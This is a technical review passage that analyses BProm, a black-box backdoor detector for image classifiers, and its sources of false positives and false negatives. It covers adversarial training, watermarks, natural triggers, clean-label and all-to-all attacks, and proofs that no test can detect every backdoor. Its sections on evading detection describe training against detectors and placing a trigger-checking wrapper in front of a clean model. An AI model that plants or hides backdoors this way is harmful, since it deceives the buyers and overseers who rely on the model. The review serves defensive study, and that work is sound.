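BProm seems to have no independent replication, no public code, and no version for language or vision-language models. In later work, Yu and colleagues compared HTell with seven detectors, and Yang and colleagues tried six defences on the BadBone models, which are made for use with visual prompts. Neither group included BProm, although it would have fitted in both comparisons.

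HTell offers some indirect support for the idea behind BProm. It feeds random points directly into the last part of a network, which turns features into classes, and flags the network if one class gets unusually strong responses. Yu and colleagues reasoned that a backdoor enlarges or distorts the region of its target class, so random points should land there more often. HTell detected 99.0% of 4,850 backdoored models and wrongly flagged 2.1% of 426 clean ones.

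This is good evidence that many backdoors change the target class's region, at least at the 10% poison rate that Yu and colleagues normally used. They didn't adapt the models to a new task, so their results aren't evidence that this change lowers prompted accuracy. HTell also requires access to the network's internals.

The lack of public code is unusual. Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences and found that about 80% came with code. In other respects, Huang and colleagues tested their method more broadly than most. Over 73% of the defences in the review used MNIST or CIFAR-10. Only about 20% of the papers used ImageNet, and very few reported running times or considered an attacker who knows the defence. Huang and colleagues did all three to some extent.

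Even a defence that its designers tested broadly may do worse in other experiments. Abad and colleagues re-ran selected defences on harder datasets and against stealthier attacks, and the defences performed substantially worse than their designers had reported. A replication of BProm could start with the Blended attack on CIFAR-10, using the same code at poison rates of 0.3% and 5%, because the published AUROC is 1.000 at the lower rate and 0.607 at the higher one.

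## Why a clean model can fail the test

Clean models often adapt badly too. Before planting their BadBone backdoors, Yang and colleagues learned prompts for unmodified models. With these prompts, their clean ResNet50, trained on ImageNet, reached an accuracy of 51.6% on CIFAR-10, 57.9% on SVHN (house numbers) and 75.7% on EuroSAT (satellite images), all of which have ten classes. A test that rejects every model below 60% would reject this one on CIFAR-10 and SVHN but accept it on EuroSAT.

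A more accurate model doesn't always adapt better. The clean ResNet50 classified 76.2% of ImageNet pictures correctly and the smaller ResNet18 only 69.8%, but the ResNet18 did slightly better on CIFAR-10, with 54.1%.

How the tester learns the prompt matters even more. The table compares these figures with those in *Understanding and Improving Visual Prompting* for clean ResNet50s trained on ImageNet.

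| New task | Yang and colleagues, arbitrary mapping | Frequency mapping | Iterative mapping |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 51.6% | 74.8% | 76.6% |
| SVHN | 57.9% | 75.6% | 75.8% |
| EuroSAT | 75.7% | 84.8% | 83.6% |

Label mapping explains only part of the gap. With an arbitrary mapping, the clean ResNet18 in *Understanding and Improving Visual Prompting* reached 63.0% on CIFAR-10, about nine points more than Yang and colleagues' ResNet18. One reason may be that Yang and colleagues used only half of the training images. So no fixed threshold can work across tasks, and a published accuracy is a poor baseline even for the same task. The tester has to adapt clean models with the same data, mapping and search as the suspect model.

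### Models that hardly any prompt can adapt

Zheng, Feng and colleagues (2021), in *Why Adversarial Reprogramming Works, When It Fails*, studied 14 combinations of network, original task and new task after finding, to their surprise, that they could not reprogram CWNet, a small network for handwritten Chinese digits, to classify Arabic ones. None of their networks had a planted backdoor, but prompted accuracy ranged from 9.0% to 98.1%. The table shows nine of the combinations, and its last column is explained below.

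| Trained on | New task | Network | Prompted accuracy | Gradient alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | Chinese digits | EfficientNet | 98.1% | 21.1% |
| ImageNet | Arabic digits | AlexNet | 90.1% | 18.8% |
| ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | AlexNet | 46.0% | 11.3% |
| Arabic digits | Chinese digits | AlexNet | 49.1% | 9.1% |
| Arabic digits | Chinese digits | CWNet | 45.3% | 13.6% |
| Chinese digits | Arabic digits | AlexNet | 21.8% | 5.3% |
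| Chinese digits | Arabic digits | CWNet | 19.1% | 4.8% |
| Nothing (random weights) | Arabic digits | AlexNet | 20.5% | 6.0% |
| Nothing (random weights) | Chinese digits | EfficientNet | 9.0% | 5.7% |

The difference between the original task and the new one explains little by itself here. Networks trained on photographs learned to read digits, while networks trained on one kind of digit struggled with the other. Zheng and colleagues also measured each network's accuracy on the new task before it had a prompt, which ranged from 2.5% to 14.3% and was unrelated to the final result. This accuracy is a crude measure of similarity, because without a prompt the networks put nearly all pictures into one or a few classes.

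The network's original training seems to matter more. AlexNet reached 90.1% on Arabic digits after training on ImageNet but only 21.8% after training on Chinese digits, about the same as with random weights. Zheng and colleagues conclude that prompts work poorly if the new task is complex, if the network is small, or if a large network learned from a small and simple dataset. In the last case, many of the network's layers do almost nothing, which leaves little for the prompt to use.

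Testing on a second external dataset helps expose this cause. The ImageNet AlexNet looks weak on CIFAR-10 but strong on digits, so a tester who tried only CIFAR-10 could easily misjudge it. A suspect model is more concerning if it does worse than comparable clean models on both an easy and a hard task than if it does worse only on the hard one.

### Why one prompt cannot suit every picture

Zheng and colleagues explain the differences with gradients. Each picture has its own gradient, but all pictures share one prompt, so the average gradient determines how much the prompt can help. If each prompt value can range from −1 to 1, and the error changes roughly in a straight line, then

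largest reduction in error ≈ |g₁| + |g₂| + … + |g_d|,

where g₁ to g_d are the values of the average gradient and d is the number of values in the prompt.

Suppose a prompt has only two values, and two pictures give the gradients (−3, −1) and (−3, 1). The average gradient is (−3, 0), so raising the first value to 1 lowers the average error by about 3. If the second picture's gradient were (3, 1) instead, the average would be (0, 0), and any small change that lowered the error on one picture would raise it equally on the other.

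Gradient alignment measures how far the pictures agree:

alignment = size of the average gradient / average size of the individual gradients,

where the size of a gradient is the sum of its absolute values. In the first case the alignment is 3/4, or 75%, and in the second it is zero.

Over the 14 tasks, alignment after the prompt was learned had a correlation of 0.98 with prompted accuracy. Low alignment therefore accompanies failure, but the correlation doesn't show which causes the other. Alignment before learning predicted accuracy poorly. For the two networks trained on Chinese digits, it was over 92%, then fell to about 5% as the prompt changed.

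A tester using BProm can measure alignment only on the shadow models. If the clean shadow models have low alignment and low accuracy, the external dataset is probably unsuitable for this kind of model. If they adapt well but the suspect model doesn't, the dataset alone doesn't explain the suspect model's poor result.

A small prompt can also fail because it gives the formula fewer terms to add up. When Zheng and colleagues reduced the prompted area from 224 to 64 pixels across, AlexNet's accuracy on Arabic digits fell from 90.1% to 76.5%, and EfficientNet's from 90.6% to 70.6%. A clean classifier with small inputs could therefore look damaged next to one with larger inputs. The tester should use the same input size and border for all models, then try a wider border. If the suspect model then matches the clean ones, its earlier low accuracy is only weak evidence of a backdoor.

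### Mistakes in the mapping and the search

A bad mapping can greatly reduce a clean model's accuracy. In *Understanding and Improving Visual Prompting*, a clean ResNet18 reached 9.3% on OxfordPets, a collection of cat and dog breeds, with a random mapping and 65.4% with an iterative one. ImageNet has classes for many of the same breeds, so a random mapping pairs breeds the model already recognises with the wrong labels. On SVHN, which has no such overlap, the choice of mapping made hardly any difference.

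To check for this, the tester can repeat the test with two or three other fixed mappings, using each one for every model. If the suspect model falls behind under only one mapping, that mapping is the likely cause. A model that falls behind under all of them may still be clean. Zheng and colleagues examined ten failures in which the networks still put most pictures into very few classes, and they estimate that remapping could correct at most three.

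Stopping the search too early or choosing a bad learning rate can also leave a clean model with a poor prompt. Yang and colleagues started with a learning rate of 40 for CIFAR-10 prompts but needed 100 for STL-10. A tester who used the same learning rate for both datasets might blame the model for a poor result.

To check the search, the tester can learn two prompts for a clean shadow model, one with the search used on the suspect model and one with gradients. If the first prompt gives a much higher error than the second, the search is too weak. The tester should also plot the suspect model's error against the number of queries. If the error is still falling at the end, the search has not finished.

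Luck also affects the result, though less. In *Understanding and Improving Visual Prompting*, the standard deviation of the ResNets' accuracy over three runs with gradients was at most 0.6 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 1.4 on traffic signs, but reached 3.4 on a very small medical dataset. Random starting points are therefore unlikely to explain a 20-point gap on an ordinary dataset. A gradient-free search may vary more, and repeating it from several starting points would show how much it varies.

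### Accuracy that is already near chance

If clean models barely do better than guessing, prompted accuracy can't separate them from backdoored ones. The EfficientNet with random weights is an extreme case. Its accuracy stayed at 11.8% on Arabic digits and 9.0% on Chinese digits after learning a prompt.

Some of the poisoned traffic-sign models in Huang and colleagues' experiments also scored close to chance on STL-10, and without a clean baseline we can't tell how much of the low accuracy is due to the poisoning.

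The tester can easily spot this problem by comparing accuracy before and after learning the prompt and counting how many classes the model uses. If a clean model still puts most pictures into two or three classes, the tester should choose another task or mapping before drawing conclusions about the suspect model.

### Shadow models that learned from too little

Shadow models trained on the reserved data are imperfect baselines. In BProm's CIFAR-10 experiments, they learn from at most 1,000 images, while the suspect model learned from 50,000. A clean shadow model and a clean suspect model may therefore differ more from each other than either does from a backdoored model trained on as much data as it was.

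It is hard to predict which errors this mismatch causes. Zheng and colleagues' results suggest that models trained on little data adapt poorly, so a clean suspect model should adapt better than the clean shadow models. If the meta-classifier used only accuracy, the mismatch would cause missed backdoors rather than false positives. But BProm's random forest uses confidence vectors. A well-trained clean model may be far more confident on certain pictures than any clean shadow model, and if the backdoored shadow models are also confident on those pictures, the forest will label the clean model backdoored.

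Huang and colleagues' main experiment had the same mismatch, yet BProm made no errors on CIFAR-10, so the mismatch doesn't always cause errors. However, their clean suspect models had the same design as the shadow models and presumably a similar training routine, while a buyer's model may differ in both.

The best control is to run the test on fully trained models known to be clean. For a public task such as CIFAR-10, the tester can train some of these models and ideally collect others that different people trained in different ways. For a private task, the tester can at least train clean models on 250, 500 and 1,000 reserved pictures and check whether the forest's score rises towards "backdoored" as the training set grows. If it does, a suspect model trained on 50,000 pictures could get a high score because of its larger training set, even if it is clean.

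### Ordinary training methods that change transfer

Adversarial training is the best-documented example of a legitimate training method that makes a clean model hard to adapt. At each step, the trainer slightly alters the training images to increase the model's error, then trains the model on the altered images. The model learns to resist small, deliberate changes to its input, which is a sensible precaution for a traffic-sign classifier.

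In *Exploring Visual Prompting*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) learned prompts for ImageNet models, some adversarially trained and some not. The table gives the prompted accuracies for ResNet50.

| New task and mapping | Standard training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs, random | 45.7% | 12.0% |
| Traffic signs, iterative | 53.9% | 17.6% |
| CIFAR-100, random | 9.6% | 5.0% |
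| CIFAR-100, iterative | 38.9% | 11.5% |
| Flowers102, random | 9.8% | 4.3% |
| Flowers102, iterative | 26.2% | 17.7% |

On traffic signs, prompted accuracy drops by 34 to 36 percentage points. When Huang and colleagues raised the poison rate from 5% to 20%, the largest drop they saw was about 19 points, although they used different models and tasks. A tester relying only on prompted accuracy could easily mistake a carefully hardened model for a backdoored one.

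Li and colleagues attribute the loss to the more complicated class boundaries of adversarially trained models. A prompt cannot change these boundaries. The researchers tried to make the prompt's task easier by merging groups of the old classes, but with a random mapping, ResNet50's accuracy on traffic signs rose only from 12.0% to 14.1%.

The tester can ask the supplier about adversarial training and add clean shadow models trained the same way. The prompt may also indicate whether a model was adversarially trained. Li and colleagues found that prompts for standard models look like random noise, while those for adversarially trained models contain recognisable shapes and textures. They learned these prompts using gradients, so a prompt found by black-box search may be too noisy for this check.

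Label smoothing is a much more common technique, and the evidence about it is less direct. The trainer takes a little of the right class's 100% target and spreads it evenly over all the classes. With ten classes and a smoothing factor of 0.1, the target is 0.91 for the right class and 0.01 for each of the others.

Zhou, Li and colleagues (2025) report in *MaxSup* that label smoothing packs each class's images into an overly tight cluster in feature space, which earlier research links to worse transfer to new tasks. In their experiment, smoothing raised the ImageNet accuracy of a small vision transformer from 74.2% to 75.9%, so a buyer checking ordinary accuracy would rate the smoothed model higher. They did not test visual prompts, so the size of any effect on prompted accuracy is unknown.

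Even if smoothing doesn't affect prompted accuracy, it could cause BProm's forest to misclassify a clean model, because it changes how confident the model is and the forest is trained on confidences. The tester can check for both effects by training some of the clean shadow models with smoothing.

Class imbalance, pruning and quantisation are plausible causes too. A model that saw few examples of some classes may have poor features for them. Pruning deletes weights that contribute little to the original task but might have been useful for the new one. Quantisation stores weights with fewer digits, and if the service also rounds its confidences, small improvements from changing the prompt may be hidden during the search. Huang and colleagues don't report tests on pruned or quantised clean models, and they don't vary class balance. Until someone measures these effects, the tester should apply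 the same treatment to a few clean shadow models and see whether their scores change.

### Ownership watermarks

Some owners plant a backdoor in a model so that they can later prove it is theirs. They train the model to give prearranged wrong labels to secret pictures. If they think someone has copied the model, they send these pictures to the suspected copy and check whether it gives the same wrong labels.

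Whether a positive result for such a model is an error depends on the type of watermark. If the secret pictures all carry the same pattern and the same wrong label, and the pattern also makes the model give that label to other pictures, the model has an ordinary all-to-one backdoor. A positive result is then correct. The owner meant no harm, but anyone who learns the pattern can use it.

If the secret pictures are unrelated and have arbitrary labels, the model may have just memorised them. In that case, no trigger works on new pictures, and the argument about the target class's region gives no reason to expect the model to adapt worse. The extra training could still change the model's outputs enough to cause a false positive.

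The natural control is a copy of the model from before the owner added the watermark. If the supplier has no such copy, they can reveal the watermark, and the tester can put its pattern on fresh pictures to see how many change class. The supplier's explanation is not enough to clear the model, because a dishonest supplier could pass off a backdoor as a watermark or reveal a harmless watermark to distract from a second, hidden trigger.

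### Natural triggers in clean models

Clean models can also have triggers that nobody planted. Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, searched 56 normally trained image, language and other models from the internet. They found 315 such natural backdoors, with at least one in every model. One patch of about 22 by 22 pixels, 0.9% of the picture, made a clean VGG16 network put 93.8% of ImageNet validation pictures into a single class. A planted trigger they used for comparison covered 4.6%.

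This weakens the idea that a small universal trigger is a sign of tampering. If a shortcut into one class makes a model hard to adapt, natural shortcuts could have the same effect. Tao and colleagues did not measure prompted accuracy, so there is no direct evidence that they do.

Comparing the suspect model with clean shadow models should partly correct for natural triggers, because the shadow models probably have some too. The correction will be poor if the suspect model has many more natural triggers or unusually strong ones. Tao and colleagues trace natural triggers mainly to the composition of the training data. A shadow model trained on 1,000 pictures may not develop the same ones as a model trained on 50,000, so fully trained clean models are again the better comparison.

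A natural trigger is not a backdoor in the sense used here because nobody planted it, so flagging a model for one counts as a false positive. But an attacker can still use it. Tao and colleagues removed the natural triggers they studied by further training, which lowered accuracy by less than two percentage points. A buyer who finds such a trigger may therefore do better to repair the model than to reject it.

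### Traffic-sign models tested with house numbers

BProm's results suggest that false positives can be very common in some settings. Huang and colleagues reported the F1 scores and AUROCs below when they tested traffic-sign models with SVHN as the external data. They give no error counts, so the last column is a reconstruction, which assumes that they again used 30 clean and 30 backdoored models and computed the AUROC from yes-or-no verdicts.

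| Attack | F1 | AUROC | Clean models flagged (reconstructed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 0.882 | 0.867 | 8 of 30 |
| WaNet | 0.667 | 0.500 | 30 of 30 |
| Adap-Blend | 0.937 | 0.933 | 4 of 30 |
| Blended, Trojan, Dynamic and Adap-Patch | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0 of 30 in each |

Let TP be the number of backdoored models the detector caught and FP the number of clean models it flagged, each out of 30. For WaNet, the AUROC of 0.500 means that TP equals FP. The F1 score is then 2TP / (2TP + 30), which is 0.667 only if TP is 30, so the detector labelled all 60 models backdoored. For BadNets, the AUROC means that TP exceeds FP by 22, and the F1 score again implies that TP is 30, so FP is 8. In all seven runs, the detector caught every backdoored model, so its only errors were false positives.

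If Huang and colleagues computed the AUROC from continuous scores instead, other error counts are possible. But a detector that flags everything would produce this same AUROC of exactly 0.500 and F1 of 0.667, so the reconstruction for WaNet seems likely to be right.

The number of false positives ranges from zero to 30 across the attacks, which is odd because clean models contain no attack. A fixed detector should classify the same 30 clean models the same way whether the other 30 have a BadNets or a WaNet backdoor, so every row should have the same number of false positives. Something else must have changed between the runs, such as the clean models, their prompts, the query pictures, the forest or the threshold.

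If the clean models stayed the same, the verdicts on them depended almost entirely on the tester's random choices. If Huang and colleagues trained new clean models for each attack, some batches must have differed greatly from others. Either way, one run is not enough, so the tester should repeat the procedure with new shadow models, prompts and queries, and should not rely on a verdict that changes from run to run.

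Huang and colleagues conclude that the choice of external data has no significant effect on BProm. This is roughly true for the CIFAR-10 models, where the same calculation for SVHN gives one false positive and one missed backdoor, both in the WaNet run. The conclusion is hard to defend for traffic signs, where the AUROC for WaNet was 0.933 with STL-10 and 0.500 with SVHN. They don't report prompted accuracies on SVHN, so we can't tell whether the flagged clean models adapted badly or merely had unusual confidences.

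### Detection without a working backdoor

In another experiment, Huang and colleagues varied the size of the trigger. BProm had an AUROC of 1.000 for every size, even when the attack hardly worked. The table gives the attack success rates.

| Trigger size | CIFAR-10, Blended | CIFAR-10, Adap-Blend | Traffic signs, Blended | Traffic signs, Adap-Blend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 pixels | 26.9% | 1.6% | 84.2% | 2.7% |
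| 8 × 8 pixels | 97.4% | 4.9% | 99.4% | 19.4% |
| 16 × 16 pixels | 99.4% | 96.3% | 99.4% | 99.7% |

A success rate of 1.6% is close to what ordinary mistakes would produce. Huang and colleagues' clean CIFAR-10 model misclassified 6.3% of pictures. If these errors were spread evenly over the nine wrong classes, the model would assign about 0.7% of the pictures from other classes to the target class without any trigger.

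BProm distinguished clean models from models with almost no usable backdoor as well as it distinguished them from models with a strong one. It may be detecting the effects of poisoned training data, such as wrong labels, or some unrelated difference in training, rather than the backdoor itself.

A positive result for such a model is useful to a buyer who wants to know whether anyone tampered with the training data, but it is close to a false positive if the buyer wants to know whether a trigger can control the model.

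Research suggests that the effect of wrong labels would depend on the new task. *Understanding and Mitigating the Label Noise in Pre-training on Downstream Tasks* (2023) tested models trained on large picture collections with deliberately wrong labels, by freezing each model and training a new final layer for other tasks. With 5% wrong labels, the models did slightly better on tasks similar to the original data, but noise made them worse on data from other domains. BProm's external data often come from other domains too. However, a prompt may respond differently to noise than a new final layer does, so the result doesn't transfer directly to BProm.

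The tester can train a few shadow models with as many wrong labels as the poisoned copies but no trigger, then give their outputs to the finished forest. If the forest classifies these models as backdoored, a positive result for the suspect model may only mean that its training data contained many wrong labels.

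## Why a backdoored model can pass

A false negative is a backdoored model that the test labels clean. It can harm the buyer more than a false positive, because the buyer deploys the model and nobody has a reason to look further. One likely source is an ordinary attack within BProm's threat model, such as Blended, for which the AUROC on CIFAR-10 was only 0.607 at a poison rate of 5%. Other sources fall partly or wholly outside that threat model.

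### All-to-all backdoors

Huang and colleagues give no scores for the all-to-all backdoors that BProm struggles with, so we don't know whether it misses a few of them or nearly all.

Their theory relies on a target class that borders on every other class, and an all-to-all backdoor need not create one. Suppose the earlier example with two coordinates has ten classes. The clean model returns class 1 if u is below 1, class 2 if u is between 1 and 2, and so on up to class 10, so each class borders only on its neighbours. An all-to-one backdoor that returns class 1 whenever v is above 0.5 makes class 1 border on all nine others. An all-to-all backdoor like the one Gu and colleagues built for digits instead returns the next class up, or class 1 in place of class 10. Class 4 then borders on class 5, as it did before, and the only new border is between classes 10 and 1.

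In the next example, a new task has ten classes and the clean model can learn it perfectly. The prompt again moves all points by the same amount. The best possible accuracy depends on where the new pictures end up relative to the threshold of 0.5, as the table shows.

| Position of the new pictures | Clean model | All-to-one | All-to-all |
|---|---|---|---|
| All below the threshold | 100% | 100% | 100% |
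| Half of each class above it | 100% | 55% | 50% |
| All above it | 100% | 10% | 90% |

In the middle row, the all-to-all backdoor does slightly more harm than the all-to-one backdoor, even though it adds only one border. So a model without a shared border doesn't always adapt well. The two backdoors differ most in the bottom row. Above the threshold, the all-to-one model gives every picture the same label, and no prompt can recover the lost information. The all-to-all model still keeps the classes apart, and moving all the pictures down by one class makes nine of the ten labels correct. A prompt can therefore get around an all-to-all backdoor by pushing the pictures to either side of the threshold, but an all-to-one backdoor only by pushing them below it.

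BProm's training examples may also be part of the problem. All its backdoored shadow models have all-to-one backdoors, so the forest may have learned to detect outputs skewed towards a single class. There is no reason to expect that skew from an all-to-all backdoor. Adding some shadow models with all-to-all backdoors might improve detection, but Huang and colleagues don't report trying this.

Backdoors that affect only one class raise the same difficulty. The Post-it attack on stop signs needs only a shortcut from one class to another, so it could leave the rest of the feature space almost unchanged.

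### Backdoors planted with correct labels

In a BadNets attack, the poisoned pictures have wrong labels. According to *Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks*, this makes them easy to catch, because even a fairly simple filter picks them out as outliers and a person looking at them will find them suspicious. A clean-label attack avoids wrong labels by altering only pictures already in the target class and leaving their labels unchanged.

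Huang and colleagues tested two such attacks. SIG adds a faint wave pattern to some pictures of the target class, and the network learns to associate the pattern with the class. LC (label-consistent) adds a trigger and also distorts the pictures slightly, which makes their ordinary content harder for a network to recognise than the trigger.

The two figures reported for each attack are 1.00 and 0.83 for SIG, and 0.95 and 0.78 for LC. The higher figure is presumably the AUROC and the lower one the F1 score, because an F1 of 1.00 for SIG would require an AUROC of 1.00 as well, not 0.83.

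If this reading is right and the experiment again used 30 clean and 30 backdoored models, BProm misclassified about 9 to 12 models for SIG and 11 to 17 for LC. The lower number in each range applies if all the errors were missed backdoors, and the higher one if all were false positives. For SIG, the near-perfect AUROC means most errors came from a misplaced threshold.

Huang and colleagues expected clean-label attacks to be hard to detect because such attacks may leave the class subspaces intact. This expectation doesn't fit well with their argument about borders, which depends on what the trigger does rather than how the attacker planted it.

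The results also suggest that BProm detects more than wrong labels. A clean-label attack has no wrong labels, so a detector that responded only to wrong labels should have had an AUROC of about 0.5. BProm's was much higher. It may also be detecting the trigger's shortcut, the distorted pictures, or some other difference in how the clean and backdoored models were trained.

Refool, an attack whose trigger imitates a reflection in a window, provides a little more evidence. BProm detected it on CIFAR-10 with an AUROC and F1 of 1.000. *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (2025) lists Refool as a clean-label attack, along with SIG and Narcissus. If Huang and colleagues used the clean-label form, correct labels alone are not enough to keep BProm from detecting a backdoor.

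### Adaptation that works around the backdoor

Prompted accuracy depends on how much the tester lets the adaptation change, and a flexible enough adaptation can hide a backdoor completely. The best evidence comes from *REFINE*, a defence in which Chen, Shao and colleagues (2025) adapt a backdoored model so that it can still be used safely. They assume that the attacker may have planted the backdoor in any way, including by interfering with training, and that the defender has some unlabelled pictures from the model's original task.

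Earlier defences of this kind alter each incoming picture to destroy a possible trigger, for example by shrinking the picture and padding its edges. Chen and colleagues tested two of them against BadNets on CIFAR-10 and found that stronger alterations stopped more attacks but also lowered accuracy on clean pictures. They attribute this trade-off to the fixed labels. Because a picture of a cat must still be classified as "cat", the defence can't change it very much, and part of the trigger may survive.

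REFINE therefore shuffles the labels first, so that, for example, the model's output "frog" stands for airplanes. An autoencoder, a network that takes in a picture and produces a new one, then learns to turn pictures of airplanes into pictures that the frozen model labels "frog". Finally, REFINE translates "frog" back into "airplane". The autoencoder has to change each picture so much that a trigger is unlikely to survive.

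Chen and colleagues report that REFINE defends effectively against backdoors on several benchmark datasets and largely maintains the model's accuracy. The frozen weights still contain the backdoor, but the model would probably pass a test that measured only its accuracy after this adaptation.

The evidence is indirect because the adapted model still sorts CIFAR-10 pictures into the CIFAR-10 classes, whereas a model in BProm's test has to learn to tell new kinds of things apart. An autoencoder is also much more powerful than a border, because it can change every pixel and treat each picture differently.

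In the extreme case, the input transformation is a network flexible enough to do the new task on its own. It could recognise a horse and replace the picture with a stored one to which the frozen model reliably assigns the label standing for "horse". The prompted accuracy would then be the transformation's accuracy, and any suspect model that can give ten different answers would pass, with or without a backdoor.

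This conflicts with the remedies for false positives. Wider borders and better label mappings help clean models adapt, but they may help backdoored models too. As a compromise, the tester can start with a small prompt and enlarge it only until the clean shadow models adapt reasonably well. If the backdoored shadow models adapt about as well by then, that combination of prompt and external data won't work for a test based on accuracy.

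### Attackers who prepare for the test

Huang and colleagues treat low poison rates and clean labels as two ways an attacker might adapt to BProm. They leave out a more direct approach, adding a term to the training objective to reduce class subspace inconsistency, because they don't know what such a term would look like.

A similar approach works against MM-BD, another model-level detector. In the bypassing attack, the attacker trains the classifier together with a second network that separates triggered pictures from clean ones by their features. The attacker trains the classifier to make this separation fail, so the two kinds of pictures end up with similar features. *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* reports that MM-BD detected none of ten such models, all based on BadNets, while the paper's improved version of MM-BD detected four. BProm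 compares prompted models and doesn't look for triggered pictures, so this attack may affect it differently.

An attacker can also aim for high prompted accuracy without any theory of subspaces. Yang and colleagues trained their BadBone models to stay accurate with a learned prompt, so a rule that rejects only models with low accuracy could pass them. BProm's forest doesn't use accuracy directly, so it might still detect that their confidences are unusual.

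A dishonest supplier could create the most difficult case for a black-box test without a clever training method, by putting a small program in front of a clean classifier. If the program finds the trigger in a picture, it returns the target class. Otherwise, it passes the picture to the classifier. Unless the prompt recreates the trigger, the tester gets exactly the answers that the clean classifier would give, so BProm must produce the same result for the backdoored model as for the clean one. In the earlier inequality, the share d of pictures on which the two models disagree is then zero, and so is the loss of accuracy.

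This supplier is outside BProm's threat model, but a buyer who can only send queries has no way to rule such a supplier out.

Some backdoors also stay inactive until the buyer fine-tunes the model, so a pass applies only to the model as the tester received it.

### The limit on universal detection

Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024) prove in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem* that no test can catch every backdoor under very general conditions.

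The setting is a game in which a fair coin decides whether a training set of N examples is clean or poisoned. If it is poisoned, each example comes from the attacker's distribution with probability γ and from the clean distribution otherwise. A standard algorithm trains a model on the set. The detector gets the model's weights and M additional clean examples, and must decide whether the set was poisoned. Its risk is the probability that it is wrong, so guessing gives a risk of one half. A detector counts as having a risk of at most α only if this bound holds for every permitted pair of clean and poisoned distributions.

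If the two distributions could be almost the same, the task would be hopeless for a trivial reason. Pichler and colleagues therefore require them to be very different, with an overlap of at most β. They also make the detector's job easier by giving it the whole training set and exact knowledge of the clean distribution. Even so, a detector with a risk of at most α can exist only if

N ≥ ½ ln(2α) + √(¼ (ln 2α)² + (β|X| − 1) · ln(1/(2α))),

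where |X| is the number of different training examples that are possible. If that number is infinite, the condition can't hold for any α below one half. For every detector, there is then some combination of clean data and attack against which it does no better than guessing.

A small example shows where the square root comes from. Suppose clean examples are drawn uniformly from a million possibilities, while the attacker draws from a secret list of 1,000 of them and replaces the whole training set. The overlap is only 0.1%. But the detector doesn't have the list, so the attacker's examples look like clean ones until one repeats, which takes about 40 draws on average. With β = 0.001 and α = 0.1, the formula also gives a minimum of 40 examples.

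|X| is much larger for images. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values with 256 levels each, so |X| is at least 256^3072. For the same α and β, Pichler and colleagues calculate that N would have to be at least 10^3697, but CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images.

They also prove that detection is possible if there are few enough possibilities. Such a detector exists whenever

α > 2|X| · exp(−2Nγ²(1 − β)² / |X|²).

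With only ten possible examples, a poison rate of 10%, and the same α and β as before, about 26,500 training examples are enough. At a poison rate of 1%, it takes 100 times as many.

BProm has less information than the detector in the first theorem, because it gets only the model's answers to queries. Its shadow models and external data don't help, since they are independent of the coin flip. So the limit also applies to BProm if it has to detect every possible backdoor.

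But BProm isn't designed to do this, since its threat model covers only all-to-one backdoors. The theorem covers the worst case over all distributions, including clean data that look like random noise and attacks no one would have a reason to carry out. Real photographs are a tiny part of the 256^3072 possible pictures. Pichler and colleagues say that detection can still work in specific scenarios, and their bound gives no estimate of how often BProm would miss a realistic attack.

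The theorem rules out any claim that BProm works against every attack. Its perfect scores on several attacks are evidence about similar attacks, but someone who knows the test may be able to find a different attack that evades it. Pichler and colleagues illustrate this with a simple detector that measures two-dimensional data along a single direction. An attacker who knows the direction can move the poisoned points and flip their labels without changing the statistics along it. With about half of 150 training examples poisoned, the detector's statistical test gave a p-value of 0.24, well above the level that would raise an alarm, although the poisoning had changed the classifier's decision boundary.

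Collecting more clean pictures doesn't remove the limit either. The bound doesn't depend on M, the number of additional clean examples, because the theorem already gives the detector the exact clean distribution. The detector lacks information about the attack, which a larger reserved dataset can't provide.

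## Setting a threshold and acting on the verdict

To turn a detector's score into a verdict, the tester has to choose a threshold, and the AUROC doesn't show how many errors that threshold will cause. With an AUROC of 0.95, 5% of clean models may score above every backdoored one, so any threshold that catches a backdoor also flags at least 5% of clean models. But with the same AUROC, 5% of backdoored models may instead score below every clean one, and a threshold can then catch the other 95% with no false positives.

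As BProm's traffic-sign results with little reserved data showed, a detector can make many errors even with a perfect AUROC. DeBackdoor, which Popovic and colleagues developed, is another example. It searches for a trigger and scores the model by how well the best one works, with a standard threshold of 95%. For LIRA, an attack that adds faint noise to pictures, its AUROC was 1.00 throughout. However, traffic-sign models with all-to-all LIRA backdoors scored only 59.3% on average, against 10.2% for clean models. At most about 62% of the backdoored models can therefore have scored above 95%, so the standard threshold would have missed more than a third of them.

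Huang and colleagues report neither a threshold nor a false-positive rate for BProm, so a tester has to work out both.

### A threshold from matched clean models

The tester needs clean models that match the suspect model in design, task, amount of training data and training method. The tester then adapts them in the same way as the suspect model. The clean shadow models used to train the forest don't qualify, because the forest has already learned to give them low scores.

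The tester scores n matched models and uses the highest score as the threshold. If the suspect model is clean and truly comparable, each of the n + 1 models is equally likely to have the highest score, so

chance of a false alarm = 1 / (n + 1).

This is 5% with 19 clean models and 1% with 99. The tester can also report how the suspect model ranks among them:

p = (1 + number of clean models that score at least as high) / (n + 1).

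A small p means few clean models look as suspicious as this one. It is not the probability that the model is clean, which also depends on how common backdoors are.

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) shows why the clean reference models have to be trained the same way as the model being tested. The paper's detector inspects the weights of fine-tuned language models, and its threshold is the highest score among held-out clean models. Two clean models trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate scored 5% and 6% above that threshold. The published false-positive rate came from models trained with a single recipe. The threshold for the Qwen model family rests on only one clean model, which implies a false-alarm chance of one half.

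A fixed threshold taken from a paper still has to be tested on clean models to find its error rate. *CLIP-Inspector* (Jindal, Anand and colleagues, 2026) compares a model's classes with one another and flags the model if any class scores at least two standard deviations above the average. If the 50 classes it usually checks had independent, normally distributed scores, the highest would pass this mark in about two thirds of clean models. It flagged only one clean model in ten, so the real scores evidently don't follow that distribution.

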